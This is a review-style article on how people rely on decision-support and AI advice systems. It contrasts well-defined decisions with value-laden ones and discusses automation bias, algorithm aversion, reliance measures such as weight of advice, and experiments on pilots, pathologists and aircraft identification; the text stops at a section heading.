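# Reliance on decision-support systems in well-defined and value-laden decisions

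## What reliance is, and how the two kinds of decision differ

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include the alarm that alerts a pilot to an engine fire, the navigation program that proposes a route, and the chatbot that someone asks whether to leave a job. Another is the risk score that a judge reads before deciding whether to release a defendant, which is a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. People who use these systems err both by following wrong advice and by disregarding correct advice. Psychologists and engineers have studied both errors since at least the early 1990s, mostly on tasks that have a correct answer. They know much less about decisions that depend on values or on how someone interprets a vague rule.

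### Trust and reliance

Reliance is what a person does with advice, whereas trust is what the person feels or believes about the adviser. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on people working with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review describes a sequence from beliefs to attitudes such as trust, then to intentions, and finally to behaviours such as reliance. Other things can intervene between trust and reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*,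 a review of 22 experiments.

Trust in a system and reliance on it also differ in experimental data. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task in which students guessed that an automated aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed, on average, about four of its six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges on the same screen were never wrong. A survey of how much people trust AI is therefore weak evidence of what they will do with its advice.

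### Errors in both directions

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. The term carries no blame: a driver who follows her navigation program down a road that closed an hour ago has over-relied on it, even if she had no way of knowing. Automation bias is narrower. It is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or its silence, despite available evidence against it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat the contrary evidence as part of the concept, so the driver shows the bias only if she passed a sign saying that the road was closed. (They go on to separate people who never looked at the evidence from people who saw it and followed the machine anyway.)

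The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated cue. Pilots in a flight simulator made one when they followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no cue. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot using autopilot who does not correct a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan.

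Accidents do not always fit these definitions neatly. When Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, the pilot at the controls had unintentionally switched off the automatic airspeed control, and the crew then failed to monitor the speed adequately. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed both lapses among the causes. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". The case resembles an omission error, because the pilots left a job to a system that was not doing it. But no system had given them wrong advice, and Hart's use of "over-relied" is looser than the definition above.

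Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. It often appears after people see the system make a mistake. A single override, or decision that departs from the system's recommendation, does not establish aversion, because the person may have information that the system lacks.

### How researchers measure reliance

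In most experiments on advice, a person answers a question, sees the system's advice and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this procedure. Researchers need the first answer because a person who agrees with the advice may have held that view already. They therefore look at the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. The switch rate is the share of these cases in which the person adopts the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an account of user studies with an AI assistant, also sorts these cases by whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance is then the share of cases with wrong advice in which the user switches, and under-reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the user does not.

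Suppose someone answers a series of yes-or-no questions and at first disagrees with the system on 20 of them. The system is right on 12 of the 20 and wrong on 8. The person switches to the system's answer on 9 of the 12 and 4 of the 8. The switch rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Over-reliance is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and under-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%.

But researchers have not agreed on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the harmful switches by all the initial disagreements, so the same behaviour produces a rate of 4 out of 20, or 20%. An older convention, which they found in 10 of the 22 studies, also counts cases in which the person was wrong from the start and the advice confirmed the error. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates of over-reliance for people who behaved identically.

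For numerical answers, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice after seeing it, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a driver expects a journey to last 40 minutes, her navigation program estimates 60, and she settles on 50. The weight she gives the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A driver who ignores the program scores 0, and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. A driver who lowers her estimate to 35 scores −0.25. Researchers commonly reset negative scores to zero, so published averages somewhat overstate how far people move toward advice.

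The formula does not include the true length of the journey. The driver's weight of advice is 0.5 whether the trip takes 60 minutes, in which case she should have moved further, or 40, in which case she should not have moved at all.

All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that a conversation has no single moment when advice arrives, and that it can affect how a user frames a problem as well as what the user concludes. A user may also accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or do the reverse, and it is unclear which of these should count as reliance.

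### Three contrasts that studies often merge

The common distinction between "objective" tasks, such as estimating journey times, and "subjective" ones, such as moral dilemmas, combines at least three contrasts. First, a question is objective if a fact settles it regardless of what the person asking would like, and subjective if the answer depends on that person's tastes or aims. Second, questions differ in verifiability, which is how easily the user can find out whether the advice is correct before acting on it. Third, a question may be factual, about what is or will be the case, or moral, about what people owe one another.

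Choosing a partner is subjective, and nobody can properly check the choice in advance, but it is not mainly a moral question. Whether a defendant will be arrested again is a factual question, but a judge cannot check a risk score when she reads it, because the outcome will not be known for months or years, and will never be known if the defendant stays in jail. How much danger to the public justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted is a separate, moral question. Some moral questions are easy, though, and almost everyone agrees that a person who finds a wallet should return it. Whether someone can check an answer also depends on their expertise. A chess program's suggested move is good or bad as a matter of fact, but an amateur often cannot tell which. Similarly, a radiologist can check a machine's reading of a scan, while the patient usually cannot.

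A well-defined decision has measurable inputs and an answer that can be checked against facts. A value-laden decision requires a person to weigh values or interpret a standard, so informed people can disagree without making a factual error. The distinction is useful, but a difference in reliance between the two kinds of decision could have several causes. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably group life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments together because none has a clear benchmark for a correct answer, but the benchmark is missing for different reasons in each. If an experiment found that people rely on a chatbot more for dating advice than for arithmetic, morality would be an unlikely explanation. The cause might instead be that dating questions have no factually correct answer, or that the chatbot's advice is hard to check.

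### A field is not a task

The same profession can involve both kinds of decision. Much of law is value-laden, but a clerk who counts the days to a filing deadline is doing arithmetic, and a judge who applies a clear rule does something similar once she has the facts. A judge who asks whether a driver took "reasonable" care has to decide what reasonableness demanded. Choosing a sentence is even more open, because the judge must weigh the harm against the defendant's prospects, which have no common unit. Navigation also involves both kinds. Finding the shortest route to an airport is a calculation, while deciding whether to divert a full aircraft for one sick passenger is partly about what the airline owes to whom.

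Even a single legal question can be of either kind. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) draws on an experiment by the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann in which 61 US federal judges, without machine advice, decided which state's law governed a fictional car accident. Kansas law capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and similar losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed her the full $750,000. Some of the judges worked under Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others worked under South Dakota's standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. A judge using the rule needs to know only where the accident happened, but a judge using the standard has to weigh the place of the injury, the homes of the two parties and the centre of their relationship.

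### When there is no agreed right answer

Klerman and Spamann fixed a correct answer for each version of the case. Under the South Dakota standard, it was the law of the state where both parties lived. By these answers, the judges were right only 52% of the time across the whole experiment. Posner and Saran gave the same papers to the language model GPT-5, which was right in all 200 runs. But they question this scoring, arguing that the standard leaves room for other answers. They quote a judge who chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and who thought the shared home state trivial by comparison. If the standard permits that reasoning, the judge made no error, and rejecting a system's advice to apply Nebraska law would not have counted as under-reliance.

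Every study of advice on value-laden decisions can show influence but not over-reliance, because over-reliance means following wrong advice and these decisions have no agreed right answer. Suppose the numbers in the driver's example are months in prison. A judge first thinks of 40, a system recommends 60, and she imposes 50, so the weight of advice is again 0.5. Whether she moved too far depends on what the sentence should have been, which informed people dispute. Random assignment can show that advice caused a difference. If researchers advise half of their participants to answer yes and the other half to answer no, and each half leans toward its own advice, then the advice caused the difference. But if both answers are defensible, the difference does not show that anyone made a mistake.

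Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had tested measures of reliance mainly on classification tasks with a fixed answer, such as naming the species of a leaf, and that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers. For open-ended questions, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcomes, meaning whether the user reached their goal or whether their well-being held up, if necessary weeks later. This suits personal advice better than sentencing, where the defendant and the victim want different things and somebody has to choose whose goal counts. Another problem with judging by outcomes is that a sound decision can turn out badly. Researchers can also look at conduct, such as whether a person opened the case file before accepting a recommendation. That detects carelessness, but it doesn't show whether the advice the person followed was good.

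Some value-laden decisions have fixed limits. A sentence above the statutory maximum is wrong whatever one thinks about punishment, and a judge who imposed one because a system recommended it would have over-relied in the strict sense. Within the statutory range, a researcher could report only how far the recommendation shifted her decision.

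## Theories of why the kind of decision should change reliance

Researchers explain reliance in at least four ways: following advice saves effort, people trust machines too much, they cannot check the machine's output, or they think machines suit some tasks and not others. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, so applying these explanations to value-laden decisions means extrapolating, and some of the extrapolations conflict.

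### Saving effort

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly a series of test scenarios. They attributed the errors of automation bias to people using an automated cue as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for looking up the information and thinking it through themselves. A pilot who sees a fire warning could compare it with the engine's other readings, but accepting the warning is quicker. The idea draws on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people put as little mental effort into a decision as they can.

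On this view, the bias does not require any special respect for machines. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following wrong cues. The link had been strong in one of the group's earlier experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to obtain. The group concluded that attention and effort matter more than beliefs when the data are harder to obtain.

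For well-defined decisions, the effort account predicts more reliance when evidence against the advice is hard to find. For value-laden decisions, the work that advice can replace is mostly deliberation. A recommended sentence saves a judge from weighing the harm against the defendant's prospects, so the account predicts that she will rely on it most in difficult cases. Advice to return a lost wallet saves no deliberation. The account therefore ties reliance to how demanding a decision is, and both well-defined and value-laden decisions can be demanding.

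The evidence for a simple version of this account is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues gave 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system that sometimes raised wrong alerts or missed real errors. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect support increased commission errors by about 66% and omission errors by 33%, compared with no support. But more complex tasks and interruptions made no difference, although both should make a shortcut more tempting. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and some of the studies found more over-reliance under heavier mental load. One possible reason for the disagreement is that advice on a difficult task can still be easy to check.

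### Trusting the machine too much

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation bias together with studies of complacency, the failure to monitor a system that seems to be working. They traced both to overtrust, which is more trust than the system's abilities warrant. Attention was also part of their explanation, because operators become complacent when other tasks compete for it.

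Overtrust can begin with a system's reputation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human one. Trust then changes with experience. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

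In a well-defined decision, users may start with too much trust, but they can correct it when the system makes a visible mistake. In value-laden decisions, mistakes are seldom visible. If a system recommends a prison sentence that is too harsh, no later failure reveals the error, so excess trust could last much longer. Whether people start with excess trust in these decisions depends on whether the reputation that systems earn in calculation carries over to questions of value. Duan and colleagues, whose work is included in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people transfer trust from one AI system to another but do not usually assume that one person is as reliable as the next. This makes a carry-over plausible, but trusting a machine's view of a moral dilemma is quite different from trusting a navigation program.

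### Weak and strong automation bias

Saving effort and trusting too much lead to different failures, which Jovchevski and colleagues call weak and strong automation bias. In weak bias, a person follows the system's cue without checking the evidence against it. In strong bias, the person has looked at that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Saving effort explains weak bias well but strong bias poorly, because someone who has already looked at the evidence saves little by disregarding it.

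Both forms require evidence that is accessible in practice and that someone trained for the job could recognise as contradictory with proper effort. A reading on the system does not count if an overworked operator has no time to open it.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the prescribing experiment as their example of weak bias, because the students made less use of information that could have exposed the wrong alerts. Their example of strong bias is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. Switching improved 29 estimates and turned 38 correct assessments, about 7% of the 560, into errors.

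An anonymous reviewer of the paper doubted that this was bias, because Rosbach's group had not controlled for the pathologists' confidence. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate, and who has seen the AI do well before, may be rational to prefer its figure, even if that figure turns out to be wrong. Strong bias would then exist only in people who are confident that a cue is wrong and still follow it, and there may be hardly any such people.

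Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A user's lack of confidence may cause overtrust, but it does not determine whether the trust is excessive. They also imagine a loan officer who believes, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that people with irregular incomes are underrepresented in the system's data, yet he defers to the system because it has generally been accurate. If the decision proves wrong, he was biased despite his low confidence, because he had reason to distrust the system in this case.

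The loan officer example is more persuasive than the general point about calibration, which uses outcomes to judge whether trust was excessive. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the problem with judging reliance this way. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should take the system's advice, and doing so is the right policy even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, by asking whether the user deferred when the AI could be expected to do better. By that standard, the 38 spoiled estimates do not establish that the pathologists were biased, but the loan officer still fails because he knew why the system might do badly on this applicant.

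Jovchevski and colleagues also point to an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that comes closer to showing that confident people defer. Participants looked at a stranger's record in a cooperation game, predicted the stranger's next move, and decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the stranger "very likely" to refuse, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

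Strong bias may still cause only a small share of errors. Manzey's group stopped the simulation once a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. Of the 11 who accepted it, 6 had not opened all the readings they needed. Another 4 had opened them but could not correctly report what they showed, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Only 1 knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Eleven students are too few to establish a rate. The 4 who looked without seeing are also hard to classify, because they tried to check but did not take in the evidence.

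In value-laden decisions, a judge who doesn't open the case file still shows weak bias, but strong bias is much harder to identify. Suppose she reads about a defendant's good prospects and still imposes the long sentence that a system recommended. She has seen a consideration against that sentence, but there are considerations against almost any sentence, so her choice alone does not show strong bias. She may also defer to the system without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk scores were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk.

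### Whether the user can check the advice

Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation, meaning the reasons or evidence an AI system presents with its advice, improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They argue that it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached that answer. In most experiments, explanations have not helped users tell good advice from bad as much as designers had hoped.

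Their clearest example is a maze. The system reports that a path runs from the entrance to the exit, and the user has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the user must solve the maze, trust the system blindly or disregard it. If the system draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. In the computer science problem of network colouring, an answer can also be easier to check than to find. Finding out whether three colours are enough to give every pair of linked points different colours may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring takes one pass over the links.

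Even the maze allows only a one-sided check, because a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that no other path exists. The same explanation is also useless if the user must decide which of three exits is nearest, since a path to the recommended exit does not show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld conjecture that the system would have to draw the shortest path to each exit.

Most explanations in the research are less informative than a path. They show which features influenced the system, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of rearrest, or which phrases in a film review made the system classify it as positive. A system can classify a review as positive and highlight real praise for the special effects, even though the review goes on to call the film terrible. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which a user might then wrongly reject.

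Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in 5 of the tests, and the team did better in all 5. In the other 24, they found no clear case in which the explanation produced such a gain, though 3 showed a gain that may have had nothing to do with the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The 5 successful tests also all used mazes or questions with a correct answer, so they provide little evidence about advice on values.

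Fok and Weld draw on older research on human groups to explain why so few tasks allow a check. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues distinguished "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from "judgmental" ones, which call for evaluative or aesthetic judgment. A group can solve a mathematical puzzle if one member has the answer, because that member can demonstrate it to the others. In a judgmental task, the group can only try to agree, because nobody can demonstrate the answer. Fok and Weld count predictions of reoffending as judgmental, so their category covers factual forecasts as well as value-laden decisions.

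This account predicts only that people will be poor at telling good advice from bad when they cannot check it, not whether they will accept or reject most of it. Other evidence points toward acceptance. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that undue trust becomes more likely as a system's output becomes harder to verify. Explanations that do not help with checking also tend to make people more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without them (40.0%).

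In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies of chatbots and other AI advisers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) also found that source citations and visible inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. But none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the advice, so they did not test whether people scrutinise some kinds of content more than others.

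Romeo and Conti draw on *Check the box!* (2023), in which Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. This may be partly because careful people check more and probably also read the applications more carefully. Telling participants that the AI might err made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

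### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how verifiability and effort combine. Suppose a system's advice is wrong 10% of the time, following wrong advice costs 100, and checking costs 5. A user who never checks loses 0.10 × 100, or 10, per decision on average. The value of a check depends on how many of the errors it catches:

value of a check = chance of an error × cost of an error × share of errors caught

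A check that catches 90% of errors is worth 0.10 × 100 × 0.90 = 9, which is more than the 5 it costs. If it catches only 30%, it is worth 3, which is less than it costs. A check breaks even if it catches half of the errors.

The user who skips the poor check will follow every piece of wrong advice, which is over-reliance in the strict sense, but she is not being lazy. Skipping the check can also be the better choice when the system is more reliable. If its advice is wrong only 4% of the time, even the check that catches 90% of errors saves just 3.60 per decision, and the user does better on average by skipping it. The calculation also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject correct advice. If it made the user of the less reliable system reject 5% of the correct advice, losing 100 each time, she would lose another 4.50 per decision on average and would do better to skip even the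 good check.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds social influence to this kind of reasoning by simulating users who learn from one another. Task difficulty and AI quality had the largest effects on over-reliance overall, but the effort of checking was one of the two strongest influences under the conditions where over-reliance was most likely. Checking collapsed when users could see others relying on the AI without checking it. The simulation simplifies checking, and nobody has yet fitted it to records of real users.

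In a value-laden decision, a user cannot calculate whether checking a recommendation is worthwhile, because there is no agreed answer against which to count errors. A judge can check whether a recommendation has the defendant's record right, but not whether the sentence is just. If she sees little to gain from checking, she may adopt the recommendation, or she may equally decide that advice she cannot check is worthless. The calculation covers only whether to check, so it does not predict which she will do.

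### Beliefs about what machines can do

The remaining explanation is that reliance depends on what people think machines are good at. Klingbeil and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti discuss, suggest that people trust machines with mechanical tasks and objective calculations but prefer humans for social, emotional or ethical judgments. People who believe that moral judgment takes empathy or intuition, and that machines have neither, will discount a machine's moral advice however good it is. If this explanation is right, people should rely on machines in well-defined decisions and show algorithm aversion in value-laden ones. Noah Castelo and colleagues have tested this contrast in experiments across many kinds of task. Doubting a machine's ability differs from the moral objection that people should not defer to a machine on such questions even if it is competent.

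Some findings fit this account badly. In the cooperation game, participants had to predict how another person would behave, which sounds like a task for human intuition, but the AI label influenced them and the expert label did not. Romeo and Conti also note that the account does not easily explain financial decisions, which mix calculation with social judgment. They cite research by Banker and Khetani in which consumers over-relied on algorithms even for choices about personal preferences. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's could either cling to their own or trust the AI too much, although the task was the same.

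People may not act closely in line with their beliefs about machines. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Beliefs about machines also differ between people and can change as the machines do. Someone who has had many sensible conversations with a chatbot about family quarrels may no longer think that machines lack what such questions require. The account would then predict less aversion, although the questions are just as value-laden.

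In value-laden decisions, people might accept a machine's advice because it is hard to check, or reject it because of their beliefs about machines. Both explanations could be right, but at different stages of the decision. Doubts about a machine's moral ability may stop people from asking for its advice, while those who do ask have no way to check the answer and may accept it. An experiment that lets people choose their adviser could therefore find aversion, while one that gives everyone the machine's advice could find strong influence.

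| Account | Well-defined decisions | Value-laden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | More reliance when contrary evidence is hard to find | More reliance when the considerations are hard to weigh |
| Overtrust | Too much reliance at first, then less after visible errors | Lasting over-trust, if the machine's reputation carries over |
| Verifiability | Users reject wrong advice where checking is cheap and effective | Users cannot sort good advice from bad and probably accept much of it |
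| Beliefs about machines | High reliance, especially on calculations | Aversion, even to good advice |

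## Experiments on tasks with a measurable answer

The first experiments on automation bias took place in flight simulators, where researchers could count errors because they controlled which instruments were right. Later experiments on prescribing, pathology and aircraft identification also had known answers. Across experiments, participants followed wrong advice in less than a tenth to about three quarters of cases. The rates varied partly because the tasks and participants differed, and partly because research groups defined a case differently.

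### Cockpit simulations

The best-known figures come from the simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots using the automated checklist did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared two electronic checklists with a paper one, and working from a checklist with working from memory. They concluded that working from memory and relying on an automatic checklist both discourage crews from gathering information. Crews could therefore stop checking even when they have no machine to defer to, which fits the view that people skip checks to save effort.

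The percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what seems to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine trip. The researchers tested a paper checklist, an electronic one on which the crew had to confirm each item, and an electronic one that marked items complete automatically. If they divided the crews evenly, 75% means three crews out of four and 25% means one out of four. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time.

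The trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) described another simulation, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

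In an experiment published in 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared how much people miss with an automated aid and without one, which these simulations did not measure. The experiment appears to be the flight task in Skitka's NASA report. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight trials, each lasting just over eight minutes. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail.

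Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them made none of these six commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it did not. At those rates, an aid that failed on about a fifth of events would have been no better than no aid, although students might have relied on it less.

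### Prescribing and pathology

Lyell and colleagues found both kinds of error in their prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. Students made 66% more commission errors with support than without it. This figure is not comparable to the 65% from the flight task, which is the share of wrong instructions that students followed. A large relative increase can still mean few errors if students rarely made them without support.

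*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 experts in a pathology experiment dropped a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of cases, a result that needs similar care. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. An estimate of 30% therefore counted as correct when the true figure was 80%, while an estimate of 24% counted as an error when the true figure was 26%.

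The 7% is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The share of initially correct experts who gave way to wrong advice must be higher. The students in the flight task followed 65% of the wrong instructions, but the aid gave only six of these in 100 events, so they followed a wrong instruction on about 4% of all events. The 65% and the 7% therefore do not show that pathologists resist bad advice better than students.

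The design also makes it hard to know how many of the 38 spoiled assessments the AI caused. No group repeated the task without the AI, and estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal even among experts. Someone who estimates 27% one week may estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. Some of the 29 improvements may also be due to this variation.

The AI did reduce the experts' average distance from the true percentage, from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. They spoiled correct assessments 19 times in 280 estimates with the time limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the limit and 19.4 without it, though this difference is tentative because each group had only 19 cases.

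In the 2026 paper, Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has been shown. They fitted an equation to all 560 final estimates:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

If two experts made the same unaided estimate but one saw an AI figure 10 points higher, the equation predicts that this expert's final estimate would be 4.4 points higher. The AI's figure counted for almost as much as the expert's own unaided estimate. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 for the expert's estimate and 0.48 for the AI's.

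It is doubtful that this is a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that it is generally rational to move about halfway toward independent, well-intentioned advice, and by that standard the experts gave the AI roughly the right weight. The equation may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert who looks at an image again may get closer to the truth unaided, and because the AI is often close to the truth too, the equation would count some of that movement as the AI's influence. Looking again probably doesn't explain all of the movement, since the experts also moved toward the AI's figure, though less, when its advice was poor.

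More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured by a version of the weight of advice bounded between 0 and 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up across four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. But experience does not protect people in every field. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. They also cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group, which found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

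### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

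People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. But random advice on a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half of the time, so people may have switched in as many as 46% of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that switching in rounds with AI advice peaked at 25% among people who knew a little about AI, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. These rates combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance and not over-reliance.

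Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. They coded switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch when the AI was right as algorithm aversion.

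| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Coded as automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

By this coding, people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the aversion figures are probably much too high. Although Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, their totals suggest that they also included rounds in which it agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there were about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516. If they did include the rounds with agreement, a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would count as having rejected correct advice.

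As a rough estimate, the AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. Cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, and if they did as well here, they already had the right answer in about 199 of those 258 rounds. Only about 30 of the 229 supposed rejections would then be real, about as many as the 29 times cadets switched to the right answer. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true number of rejections may well be higher. Even a real rejection may not show aversion, because the cadet may have been confident in the first answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

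The finding on automation bias is more secure. In their statistical model, cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and the public had an 18.2% chance. These rates somewhat understate susceptibility, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. Still, most people did not follow the machine's wrong advice, so a measurable answer is not enough to produce widespread over-reliance.

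The contrast with the flight task may come from differences in experimental design. Skitka's students had to keep tracking a target while the aid indicated which button to press, and they could follow its advice without forming their own view. People in the aircraft experiment did one task at a time and had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

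It is also unclear why the cadets did better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training in AI may have helped. The gap remained after they adjusted for knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice, but the cadets also took the survey three years later and earned course credit. Cadets switched at similar rates for an AI system and a human analyst. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which suggests they cared more about evidence of reliability than whether the adviser was a machine.

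Researchers could count errors in this experiment because each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. They cannot tell from the results how people would use advice on a choice between values, such as how certain an officer should be before firing on an aircraft.

### Task difficulty

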